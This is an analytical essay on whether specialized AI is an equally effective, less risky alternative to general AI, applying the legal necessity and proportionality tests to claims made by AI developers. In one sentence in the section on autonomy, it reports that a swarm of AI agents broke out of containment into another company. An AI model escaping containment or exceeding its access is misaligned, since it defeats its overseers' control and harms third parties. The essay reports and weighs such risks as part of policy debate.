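# Specialized AI as an equally effective, less risky alternative to general AI

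## The proposal to build specialized AI instead of general AI

Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that can handle almost any intellectual task a person can. Their leaders openly say that this is risky, but they justify the risk mostly by the benefits they expect, such as cures for diseases, faster science, and economic growth. Some critics reply that most of these benefits do not require general AI. Some specialized AI systems already do a single job, such as predicting the shape of a protein, far better than any human can, and more systems like them might deliver the cures and discoveries with less danger. If the critics are right, these benefits are not a reason to take the greater risk of building general AI.

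Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the developers' side in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He counts loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption among the risks, and he wants companies to slow down but not stop. He argues that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves it to authoritarian governments.

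Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, thinks that slowing down is not enough. His non-profit, ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence but allow other AI development. He defines superintelligence as autonomous AI that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill for such a ban, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced one in the United States.

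Some drug-company executives doubt that AI will deliver the promised cures. Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, dismissed as "complete BS" a technology leader's claim that AI would cure 90% of human disease in seven years, according to Mint's *Silicon Valley promises AI will cure disease. Drugmaker CEOs aren’t buying It*. Such doubt may count against specialized systems too. Eli Lilly's chief executive David Ricks, whom Marcus quotes in *F Cancer*, makes the narrower criticism that language models do poorly on biology and chemistry because they learn from human language. His criticism somewhat favours systems that learn from molecules.

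### The kinds of AI in dispute

Nearly all modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers that developers adjust repeatedly until the network scores well on some task. Much of the difference between specialized and general AI comes from what developers choose to score.

Specialized AI, which much of the literature calls narrow AI, does one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) observes that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, developers can probably construct a score and train a system to beat people at it. Such a system may produce outputs that surprise everyone, but it needs retraining before it can do anything else. A top chess program, for example, makes moves that no human could foresee,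 but it can only play chess. The approach is limited because somebody has to define the task and the score first, and it is not obvious that "find out what causes this disease" can be put in that form.

General-purpose AI handles many kinds of task, including some for which nobody deliberately trained it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. The models behind them change every few months, and the newsletter *AI #195* (Zvi, November 2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra among the newest. Aguirre argues that predicting text well takes many different abilities, including some arithmetic, law and chemistry, so a model that gets good at it learns them too. This is a response to some people's objection that these models are really specialized, because their basic training consists of predicting the next piece of text. After that basic training, developers train the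 models further on feedback about many sorts of work.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. There is no agreed example, but Aguirre imagines a single system in a research hospital that reads every new medical paper, suggests diagnoses, designs treatments, manages the clinical trials and schedules the staff, each at least as well as the hospital's best specialist. Definitions vary. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home. Aguirre mentions leaked documents showing that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. Claims that AGI already exists are now common, and they depend heavily on the definition used. "General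 AI" covers both general-purpose models and AGI.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. Whether a system is an agent doesn't depend on how many kinds of tasks it can do. A bot that bids in online auctions is an agent but highly specialized, while a chatbot that answers one question and waits for the next is general but hardly an agent. Developers can turn the chatbot into an agent by giving it tools, such as web search and the ability to run programs, and software that feeds the results back to it so it can plan the next step.

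Aguirre gives "tool AI", an older term in the AI safety debate, his own definition. He uses it to mean AI that stays under human control and does not combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. This would include specialized AI such as AlphaFold, but also much else, such as a coding assistant whose user checks and approves each change.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

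Aguirre defines tool AI using ratings of a system's autonomy, generality, and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if its scope is wide, it succeeds at tasks it was not deliberately trained for, and it has a real ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching a human expert on the tasks the system does best and, for a general system, on a broad range of tasks.

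| System | Strong autonomy? | Strong generality? | Strong intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No | Yes |
| Self-driving car | Yes | No | Depends on how well it drives |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI's chatbot model of 2023) | No | Yes | No |

Most of these ratings are Aguirre's. He does not rate AlphaFold's autonomy, but it has very little, since it takes in a protein sequence, returns a structure and stops. He also does not rate the car's intelligence, which would depend on whether it drives as well as an expert. Either way, its skill is limited to driving.

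Aguirre bases his proposed rules on the view that the danger lies in combining the three properties. Developers would face no requirements before training a system that is strong in only one. They would have to register with a national authority if the system were strong in two, and the authority would have to approve a safety and security plan in advance if it were strong in all three. He would prohibit the very largest systems in this last group, such as those trained with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, until countries agreed to lift the cap. Generality alone does not worry him much, and he places AlphaFold and GPT-4 in the same tier.

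The GPT-4 row is out of date. Aguirre already counted o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that was new when he wrote, as strong in intelligence. Companies now run such models as agents, and Miotti recounts that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and into another company. Under Aguirre's wording, a system qualifies as autonomous if someone could easily make it so, which means the leading chatbots of late 2026 are arguably strong in all three properties. That would not make them AGI, which has to match top experts at essentially everything. But it puts ordinary commercial products close to or over the line he wants to draw, and following his proposal would require more today than when he published it.

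*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, also uses three dimensions, though slightly different ones: performance, generality and autonomy. It grades performance by the share of skilled people a system outperforms. AlphaFold reaches the top grade, level 5, at its single task, while the chatbots of 2023 earn level 1 as general systems. Both schemes treat excellence and generality as separate achievements.

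### Today's models and AGI as comparators

Whether specialized AI could replace general AI depends on which general AI one has in mind. For general-purpose models, companies and their employees have reported results that other people can check. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece, cites Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company's engineers merge, and OpenAI's claim that its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, has said he believes he found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis while working with Claude, though Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the claim as unverified. These reports deserve caution because the companies and employees are describing their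 own products.

According to the Korea Times piece, AI has done best in fields with plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers, such as coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. Cancer research has much less of these, so a model's success with mathematical proofs is weak evidence that it will find cures.

The benefits of AGI are forecasts. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), the best-known description of them, calls its predictions "guesses", though educated ones. Amodei's later *Policy on the AI Exponential* offers more evidence, noting that within four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This progress is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but the forecast still extrapolates from software to medicine, and Amodei has a commercial interest in it because his company sells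 AI.

Whether specialized AI looks better than general AI can depend on which systems are compared. If a specialized model predicts protein structures better than every chatbot, nobody needs a chatbot for that task. But this result isn't evidence about AGI, which would by definition match human experts at nearly everything and could presumably use the specialized model as a tool. Similarly, if AGI would cure most diseases within a decade, it would beat every existing specialized system, but only because a future system is being compared with present ones. A fairer comparison would give specialized AI the same time and similar funding. Comparisons of harms should also distinguish present systems from future ones. Some harms from current general-purpose models have already happened, whereas human extinction caused by AGI is a forecast. A critic who dismisses the promised cures as speculation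 cannot consistently treat extinction as established.

### The claim that other AI could take its place

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues that tool AI can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants" without AGI. He says that people have barely begun to use the AI systems they already have, and that some of the most capable ones, which recognize speech, play games or make scientific predictions, are much narrower than a chatbot and need far less computation. In his view, fields such as nuclear physics and medicine already have enough scientists, and he would give them better instruments instead of building digital replacements for them.

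The "(almost)" matters, and Aguirre acknowledges that cures, for example, will take longer. If some great benefit turns out to need AGI, he would have humanity wait until it can build AGI with guarantees of safety, because almost everyone would still get the benefit later, whereas a fatal mistake would be permanent. This is a good argument about humanity as a whole, but it is weaker for people who are ill now, who get little consideration in the phrase "almost everyone".

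Karl von Wendt argued more directly for specialized AI in a 2023 essay. He thinks humanity can have "an amazing future" without AGI, just as cars, aircraft and other single-purpose machines have created a world that would look like magic to someone from the seventeenth century. He expects similar progress from specialized AI, including cures for most diseases, and considers AlphaFold more valuable to humanity than language models. He argues that specialized AI is safe because a system like AlphaFold does not need a model of the world that includes itself, and so has no reason to seek power or protect its own existence.

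Von Wendt accepts that a superintelligent AGI could do many things that no network of specialized systems could. But he claims that, as long as nobody knows how to make an AGI reliably pursue human goals, specialized AI offers a better future than anything people could get from AGI before losing control of it. He also warns that specialized systems could help people build weapons of mass destruction, or could interact until together they behaved like an AGI.

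Von Wendt wants developers to turn away from general intelligence and towards specialized systems. Aguirre's Keep The Future Human allows general systems at human level, "oracles" that are clever and general but only answer questions, and combinations of several components under human supervision. Aguirre's claim is weaker and so easier to defend. If some branch of research needed a general-purpose chatbot, that would undermine von Wendt's position but not Aguirre's, provided that people kept the chatbot under control. Evidence for Aguirre's tool AI is therefore not necessarily evidence for specialized AI.

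Defenders of general AI hold that the hardest parts of research, such as choosing the question, connecting distant fields and changing course when an experiment fails, require one system that can do all of them, and that no collection of single-task systems will match it. In their view, abandoning general AI would mean losing cures that could save many lives, and perhaps leaving the technology to governments that would put it to worse use.

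Under the necessity test, a standard tool of courts and public-health ethicists, a harmful measure is unjustified if a less harmful alternative would achieve its purpose. Suppose a town wants to stop drivers from speeding past a school. Closing the road would stop them, but residents would lose their route to work. If a speed bump slows the cars just as well, the town can't justify the closure by appealing to children's safety, because the bump protects them too. In the dispute over AI, general AI is the road closure, specialized AI is the proposed speed bump, and the purpose is cures and scientific progress. The test is harder to apply if the bump slows most of the cars but not all of them, because the result then depends on how strictly one reads "just as well".

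## What "equally effective" means in law and ethics

Courts mostly apply the necessity test to governments that limit people's rights. Germany's Constitutional Court, for example, calls a law necessary if the legislature could not have chosen an equally effective means that limited rights less. Bilchitz (2014), in *Necessity and proportionality*, describes the test as one part of a longer inquiry called proportionality. A court first asks whether the government has a legitimate purpose, and then whether the measure helps achieve it. It then applies the necessity test. If the measure passes, the court moves to balancing and asks whether the benefits are worth the harm.

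Courts need balancing because a measure can be the only way to achieve something and still be wrong. Suppose a law let the police shoot a thief dead whenever nothing else would save the property. No milder alternative exists in those cases, but most people think a life matters more than property.

Public-health ethics has a similar rule. The bioethicist James Childress and colleagues, in *Public Health Ethics* (2002), hold that a policy which overrides a moral consideration such as liberty or privacy must be effective, proportionate and necessary, infringe as little as possible, and have a public justification. They illustrate necessity with tuberculosis. Health authorities could detain patients until they finish treatment, or offer them incentives to finish it. Other things being equal, incentives take priority, and anyone who prefers detention must give reasons for thinking it necessary.

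### Applying the test to AI

The burden of general AI is a risk to everyone, including people who never agreed to it. The analogy with law is weak in several ways. Most AI developers are private companies, which do not limit anyone's rights in the way a statute does. A risk also differs from a restriction, because someone barred from a trade definitely loses something, while someone exposed to a 5% chance of disaster will probably lose nothing. And many of the people at risk from AI would also benefit from the cures. The question is still worth asking, since anyone who puts others in serious danger without their consent owes them a justification. But the test is then an ethical argument, which a court ruling about road signs or sweets cannot settle.

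The same test applies to what critics of general AI propose. If a government banned superintelligence, as Miotti wants, it would be limiting developers' freedom, and courts usually hear cases about state measures of this kind. A court could ask whether a milder rule, such as Amodei's slower pace or Aguirre's system of registration and approval, would prevent disaster equally well. Anyone who adopts a reading of "equally effective" for general AI should apply the same reading to the ban.

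### Which alternatives are possible

Bilchitz breaks the necessity test into four steps. A court lists the possible alternatives, asks how well each would serve the purpose, estimates how much each would burden people's rights, and compares them overall. He thinks every step requires judgment and that the usual formula hides this.

Even the list of alternatives depends on what "possible" means. If every imaginable alternative counted, hardly any law would survive. The American judge Harry Blackmun remarked that only an unimaginative judge could fail to think of something a little less drastic in almost any situation. Physical possibility is also too broad a standard, since a city could carry people over its streets in cable cars but might never be able to afford it.

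Bilchitz settles on practical feasibility as the standard, though he warns that governments can abuse it by pleading poverty. In *S v Williams* (1995), South Africa defended the whipping of juvenile offenders partly by saying it lacked the resources for other punishments. The Constitutional Court considered the available alternatives, including community service and correctional supervision, and said the state should find the resources. An AI company makes a similar plea when it says nobody will fund specialized systems, and it is partly describing its own choices.

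An alternative can also be a milder version of the same measure. In *Necessity*, Aharon Barak (2012), a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, cites an Israeli judgment that requires the legislature to start with the mildest measure and move up step by step until it achieves its purpose. Several of his examples are laws that went too far. One freed Israel from liability for any damage its security forces caused in conflict zones. Its purpose was to exclude liability for combat damage, so the court held that the legislature should have exempted only combat.

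On this model, the alternative to general AI could combine specialized systems, used wherever they work well, with general systems kept under tight control for the remaining tasks. This proposal is close to Aguirre's tool AI and harder to dismiss than a plan to do without general systems altogether.

### How well the alternative must work

Barak reads the test strictly. He says an alternative counts only if it advances the purpose equally, and Bilchitz notes that Barak also excludes any alternative that costs the state more, so only the harm to the right may differ. This reading is attractive because it avoids difficult trade-offs. If a milder measure works equally well and costs the same, a government that insists on the harsher one hurts people without gaining anything. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy defends the test on similar grounds. He thinks the law should realize rights as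 far as possible, so a legislature may not sacrifice them when it gains nothing in return.

Under the strict reading, critics of general AI have a powerful argument if a specialized model would do some job as well and as cheaply as AGI, because developers could not then use that job to justify the risks of AGI. But specialized AI would not count as equally effective if it produced cures a year later than AGI would, or if a hundred separate systems cost more to build than a single general one.

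The Supreme Court of Israel applied the strict reading in *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004). Palestinian villagers northwest of Jerusalem had challenged the route of a barrier that the army was building to keep attackers out of Israel. According to *Judgment of the High Court of Justice in Beit Sourik*, by the Israeli human-rights group B'Tselem, an organization called the Council for Peace and Security proposed another route that would have done the villagers much less harm. The three judges, including Barak, accepted the army's view that this other route would give Israelis less security, so the army's route passed the necessity test. At the balancing stage, however, the court rejected thirty of the forty kilometres in dispute because they did too much harm for the security they provided.

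So a measure that passes the strict test may still be unjustified. If specialized AI is ruled out as an alternative because it would be slightly less effective, developers still have to show that the extra benefits of general AI are worth the extra danger.

The Supreme Court of Canada used a looser standard in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that an alternative must achieve the government's objective "in a real and substantial manner", though not necessarily to exactly the same degree. Bilchitz bases his moderate reading on this phrase. Under that reading, specialized AI could count as an alternative even if it delivered fewer cures than general AI, or delivered them more slowly, as long as it still delivered many. The phrase sets no minimum number of cures.

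Courts that recite the strict formula do not always follow it. German food regulations once banned the sale of certain sweets made mainly of puffed rice with cocoa powder, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The Constitutional Court held that the ban was unnecessary because a label would protect shoppers equally well. In retelling the case, Barak also calls labelling equal in efficiency to the ban.

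But as Bilchitz points out, labelling is not really as effective as a ban. Some shoppers don't read labels and may buy the product by mistake, which a ban would prevent. Alexy's claim that labelling serves consumer protection "broadely equally well" is more accurate. Although the court stated the strict reading, it in effect applied the moderate one by accepting a few mistaken purchases so that manufacturers could go on selling their sweets.

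American courts use a standard that also sounds strict. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the US Supreme Court struck down parts of a law against indecent material online, saying that the burden on adults' speech was unacceptable if less restrictive alternatives would be "at least as effective". *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) concerned a later law meant to keep children away from online pornography. The alternative was filtering software that parents could install. Filters miss some pages and wrongly block others, but the law did little about foreign websites. The Court said that the government had to show that filters would be less effective than the law, not just that they had flaws.

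This is a useful precedent for AI. Specialized systems have obvious gaps, but a fair comparison is with what general AI would actually deliver, including its gaps, rather than everything its developers hope for.

### Weighing the burdens

Once a court knows which alternatives work well enough, it estimates how much each one burdens people. Bilchitz says this requires understanding what the right is for, because some measures affect the core of a right and others only its edges. The estimates will be rough. Alexy, for example, grades interferences with rights as minor, moderate or serious.

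A risk of human extinction would be serious by any measure. But a fair estimate would also include the dangers of specialized AI, such as the misuse of biological design tools, which predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological material.

Alexy adds that the more serious an interference, the more certain a government should be of the facts it relies on. By that rule, a company that exposes everyone to a risk of extinction should have strong evidence that nothing safer would achieve its goal. Developers can reply that the risk is itself a forecast, and that Alexy's rule gives no guidance on how to treat a burden that may never materialize.

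It also matters who judges the evidence. Courts often soften the strict formula by deferring to the legislature about whether a milder alternative exists. Bilchitz objects that this leaves the decision to the body whose measure is being challenged. He would give the government's view extra weight only where it has real expertise and the evidence is finely balanced. Similarly, AI companies know more than anyone else about what their models can do, so their opinion deserves some weight, but they also have a large financial interest in the answer.

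### Objections to the two readings

The overall comparison is simple on the strict reading. Every alternative still on the list serves the purpose equally well, so the court just picks the one that does least harm. But the list will usually be empty, because two policies hardly ever achieve exactly the same thing at exactly the same cost. Almost any measure can therefore pass. A developer could defend general AI by finding a single benefit that specialized AI would deliver slightly later. A government could defend a ban on superintelligence just as easily, by arguing that a slowdown would prevent slightly fewer disasters. Bilchitz adds that courts may apply the formula strictly when they want to save a measure and loosely when they want to strike it down. People who argue about AI are tempted to do the same.

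The moderate reading avoids this problem but creates another. If one measure serves the purpose better and another burdens people less, someone has to decide whether the smaller burden makes up for the loss of effectiveness, which is already a kind of balancing. Dieter Grimm, a legal scholar whom Bilchitz discusses, objects to mixing the steps this way. He thinks that judges who do so deceive themselves, because they make value judgments while appearing to apply a neutral test, and that their rulings become less predictable.

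Bilchitz replies that the balancing within the necessity test is narrower than the final balancing. It compares means only by how well each serves the purpose and how much each burdens the right. The final balancing is about whether the purpose is worth the burden at all, as in the case of the thief. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the value judgment. However "effective" is defined, somebody still has to decide how many delayed cures to accept in exchange for a lower chance of catastrophe.

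### Experiments on necessity and balancing

The choice of test can change what people decide. *Necessity or balancing* (Steiner, Netzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) reports experiments comparing the necessity and balancing tests, and *Proportionality in Public Policy*, a summary of the wider research project, describes their design. The first two studies had 440 and 474 participants, none of whom already knew the legal doctrine of proportionality. Some read an explanation of the doctrine based on necessity, some one based on balancing, and some one based on both. Comparison groups read only about suitability, the requirement that a measure help to achieve its purpose, or read no explanation. People who read about necessity tended to think that the doctrine protected rights most strongly. Reading about balancing did not strengthen that impression any more than reading about suitability did.

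In the third study, 322 practising lawyers and law students applied either the necessity test or balancing to a proposed law that set public safety against suspects' right to due process. Those who applied the necessity test were more likely to reject the law than those who applied balancing.

Both groups considered the same proposal, so the difference came from the question each was asked. Someone who asks whether there is a safer way to get the benefits of general AI may therefore judge it more harshly than someone who asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The experiment cannot show which of them is right, because a more protective decision isn't always a better one. It also wasn't about technology, so its result might not carry over to AI.

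Other studies in the same project give reasons to distrust balancing. Daniel Statman and colleagues asked experts on the ethics and law of war how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack on an enemy headquarters. Among the academics who gave a number, the median answer was 125, but the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 450. Military officers also disagreed widely, and their median answer was 50.

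In another experiment, 331 lawyers and legal academics judged whether a planned targeted killing was proportionate. Their answers depended on the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm, as they should. But political "hawks" had a 90.9% chance of calling a plan proportionate, compared with 52.1% for "doves". If experts disagree this much about military attacks, they will probably disagree at least as much about AI. Such disagreement weakens the moderate reading, which depends on some balancing, but it doesn't help the strict reading much, because that reading only postpones the balancing to the next step.

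### How the wording of the purpose decides the result

Both readings measure an alternative against the purpose, so whoever words the purpose greatly influences the result. Barak observes that the more specific the wording, the harder it is to find a milder way of achieving the purpose.

In the Canadian case, Alberta introduced photographs on driving licences in 1974 but exempted people with religious objections until 2003. Members of the Wilson Colony, who are Hutterites (Christians who live communally), believe that having their picture taken breaks the Second Commandment. They asked for licences without photographs, marked as not valid for identification. The majority in the lower court had suggested that the photo rule could only serve traffic safety, since the law behind it dealt with that subject. A licence without a photograph might serve that purpose fairly well, because a photograph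 does not improve anyone's driving, though the police would find it harder to check who was at the wheel.

The Supreme Court of Canada worded the purpose differently and upheld the rule. It held that the province wanted a complete digital bank of drivers' faces to prevent identity theft. Any exemption would make the bank incomplete. The Asper Centre's case summary, *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony*, explains that no milder alternative remained once the government sought photographs of all drivers.

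The judgment that contains the moderate formula also shows that the formula helps little when the purpose is narrow enough. McLachlin herself warned against defining an objective so strictly that no alternative could satisfy it, and it is hard to see how the objective of a "complete" bank avoids this problem. The province had evidence that someone could use exemptions to hold several licences in different names, but the exemption had lasted almost thirty years with no evidence of harm, and only a few hundred Hutterites needed it.

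Either side of the AI debate can also define the purpose to favor its own conclusion. If the purpose is to cure diseases, specialized AI is a serious candidate. If the purpose is to build a system that can do any research task a scientist can do, only AGI will serve, because that purpose describes AGI. Critics of AGI can cheat in the opposite direction by choosing a purpose as narrow as predicting protein structures, or as vague as "to improve health", so that even a weak alternative seems to achieve it.

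One way to detect an unfair wording is to ask why anybody wants the thing it describes. Alberta wanted a complete photo bank to prevent identity theft, so the court could have asked how much more identity theft the exemption would cause. Similarly, most people would presumably want an artificial scientist for its discoveries, which would make it one possible means to them. The narrow wording would be fair only if people valued the system for its own sake.

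### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose the purpose is to cure diseases and advance science. General AI would provide 100 units of benefit but has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, while specialized AI would provide 70 units and has a 0.5% chance. A catastrophe would eliminate the benefit and cause a further *C* units of harm.

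Specialized AI fails the strict reading because 70 is less than 100, and it would fail even at 99. It may pass the moderate reading, since 70% of the benefit is arguably "real and substantial" and the risk is ten times lower. But the size of the catastrophe should matter too. If *C* were only 100 units, general AI would still be the better choice on average, and it would be wrong to reject it just because a decent alternative existed. This is a reason to include some balancing in the moderate reading, as Bilchitz does.

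We can do this balancing by comparing average results. General AI has a 95% chance of providing its 100 units, for an average benefit of 95 units, and its average loss from catastrophe is 0.05 × *C*. Specialized AI has a 99.5% chance of providing 70 units, for an average benefit of 69.65, and its average loss is 0.005 × *C*. General AI therefore provides 25.35 more units of benefit on average, but its average loss is 0.045 × *C* greater. It has the better average result only if *C* is less than 25.35 ÷ 0.045, or about 563 units, which is about 5.6 times everything that general AI could provide. A severe cyberattack might do less harm than that, but human extinction would almost certainly do more.

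The result also depends on whether the balancing includes the alternative. If general AI only has to do more good than harm, it passes as long as *C* is below 1,900 units, because 0.05 × 1,900 is 95. When *C* is between 563 and 1,900 units, general AI would pass both the strict necessity test and this kind of balancing, even though specialized AI would be better. The Israeli court avoided this sort of mistake by considering the rejected route again when it balanced.

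Now suppose developers reword the purpose as automating everything a scientist does. General AI still scores 100 units, but specialized AI scores only 15.

| | General AI | Specialized AI, original purpose | Specialized AI, reworded purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit if there is no catastrophe | 100 | 70 | 15 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Average benefit | 95 | 69.65 | 14.93 |
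| Average result if *C* is 1,000 | 45 | 64.65 | 9.93 |

Specialized AI still fails the strict reading. It now probably fails the moderate reading too, because 15% of the benefit is hard to call substantial. Balancing also becomes much more favorable to general AI, which wins unless a catastrophe would do more than about 1,779 units of harm. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, rewording the purpose changes the winner from specialized AI to general AI, even though the risks and the number of patients specialized AI would cure stay the same.

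## Which benefits the alternative would have to match

A fair wording of the purpose should start from what developers say general AI is for. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, all promise benefits beyond curing diseases.

### What developers promise

The most detailed promises are in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024. It covers physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning. In biology, he expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. According to McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, he has in mind advances such as treating or preventing nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his suggestion that life expectancy could double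 to 150, which he bases on its rise from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. But he admits that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing childhood deaths and that slowing ageing would take different methods, so that gain is weak evidence that life expectancy could double again.

The five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei prefers this term to AGI and uses it for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In September 2026, however, he forecast cures for most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The two forecasts are consistent only if powerful AI is about to arrive.

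Amodei is less confident about society than about biology. He thinks the same speed-up could cure or prevent most mental illness, but he is less sure that AI can make poor countries rich, because corruption and weak institutions get in the way. He also sees no strong reason to think that AI naturally favours democracy or peace. Even so, in January 2026 he predicted sustained economic growth of 10–20% a year, according to the investment site Longport. At that rate an economy would double every four to seven years.

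Altman's promises are broader and contain fewer numbers. The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* reports that in April 2026 he described OpenAI's goal as putting truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. In May he said that AGI should speed up research, companies and individuals' own projects. Financial Express' *Sam Altman wants to ‘increase efforts on developing personal AGI’* calls the AGI for individuals' projects "personal AGI". A plan he published in June with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, compares AI to electricity. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* explains that billions of people would use cheap AI to start businesses, solve problems and make discoveries.

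Altman is more cautious than Amodei about medicine. In October 2026 he said he hoped AI would identify a candidate treatment for one major disease within a couple of years, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years*. The candidate would still need testing, and many candidates fail.

Hassabis sums up his plan as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." In Mint's October 2026 profile, *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expects AGI within two to three years and says it is time to actually cure cancer, though he gives no date for doing so. He made his largest claim in July 2026, when he wrote that the effect of AGI might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times as fast, according to *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame.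 He mentioned faster drug discovery, new sources of clean energy, new materials, and a future in which scarce resources no longer hold humanity back.

### Five purposes

These promises serve at least five different purposes, and specialized AI has a much better chance with some than with others.

| Purpose | A developer's claim | Possible measure | Does the purpose itself presuppose generality? |
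|---|---|---|---|
| Treating disease | Amodei, September 2026: most major diseases cured in 5–10 years | Years of healthy life gained | No |
| Scientific discovery | Hassabis, July 2026: new clean energy and materials | Discoveries that other scientists confirm and use | Not for a named problem |
| Protection from catastrophe | Altman, April 2026: resilience to new pathogens and cyberattacks (no figure) | Deaths and damage prevented, minus any that AI adds | No |
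| Economic growth through automated labour | Amodei, January 2026: growth of 10–20% a year | Output per person | Largely, because jobs differ so much |
| Strategic advantage | Amodei, October 2024: a clear lead for democracies (no figure) | Military and technological lead over rivals | Only if rivals have general AI |

The purpose is to find cures, and a patient who needs one does not care what kind of system found it. Amodei thinks general AI is the way to find them. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that invents methods and runs experiments, and says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that AI will merely analyse biologists' data. He may be right that general AI is the best means, but that claim needs evidence.

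Hassabis is pursuing AGI, but he is also trying a more specialized route. He runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026). The company's models estimate, among other things, how molecules will interact with their targets in the body. This shows that someone who wants AGI can aim at cures without waiting for it, though it doesn't prove that such models are enough.

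Protection from catastrophe is a reason to build general AI only to the extent that it exceeds the danger that general AI adds. The dangers that Altman wants society to withstand include AI models that make it easier to create a pathogen. If general AI helps to stop an epidemic that it also helped to start, developers can't count its help as a benefit without counting its role in starting the epidemic as a harm.

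Strategic advantage is unusual because it depends on what other countries do. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly and slow its adversaries down. The coalition would then use its military superiority while offering to share AI's benefits with countries that support it. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* reports that in January 2026 he still wanted democracies to outpace autocracies, but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. If an autocracy is close to building general AI, protein models will not protect other countries from it. But if both sides gave up general AI and could verify that the other had done so, neither would need it to keep up. Strategic advantage is therefore a reason to build general AI only while such an agreement is out of reach.

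### The argument that most of the value lies outside research

The developers' most attractive promises concern science and medicine. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from elsewhere in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 article from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They say Amodei, Hassabis and Altman hold the opposite view.

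Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that automated all research and development (R&D) and nothing else would be very valuable, probably adding at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But they claim that the same technology would be worth even more in ordinary jobs.

From 1988 to 2022, US output per hour of work rose by about 1.9% a year. About half of this came from capital deepening, which means more machines, buildings and other equipment per worker. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and equipment cannot explain. US government statisticians attribute 0.2 of those points to privately funded R&D, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public R&D added about as much. R&D therefore accounts for around 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or roughly 20%. Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and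 the spread of existing knowledge.

They point out that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which they think is around five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. Automating the work that costs the most would therefore create the most economic value, and most of that work is outside R&D.

Erdil and Barnett dispute the idea that AI will automate science first because science is mostly thinking. They went through 14 tasks that an American survey of occupations lists for medical scientists, and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The other tasks include preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and directing studies. By the time AI can do all of this, they argue, it will also be able to do most other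 jobs. That is a good reason not to expect fully automated science soon, but a specialized tool can help a scientist without taking over the whole job.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, specialized science tools could match general AI's benefits to medicine without providing most of general AI's economic value. Specialized AI can also automate some ordinary work, such as driving. But many jobs consist of small, varied tasks, and few companies would pay for a separate system for each task.

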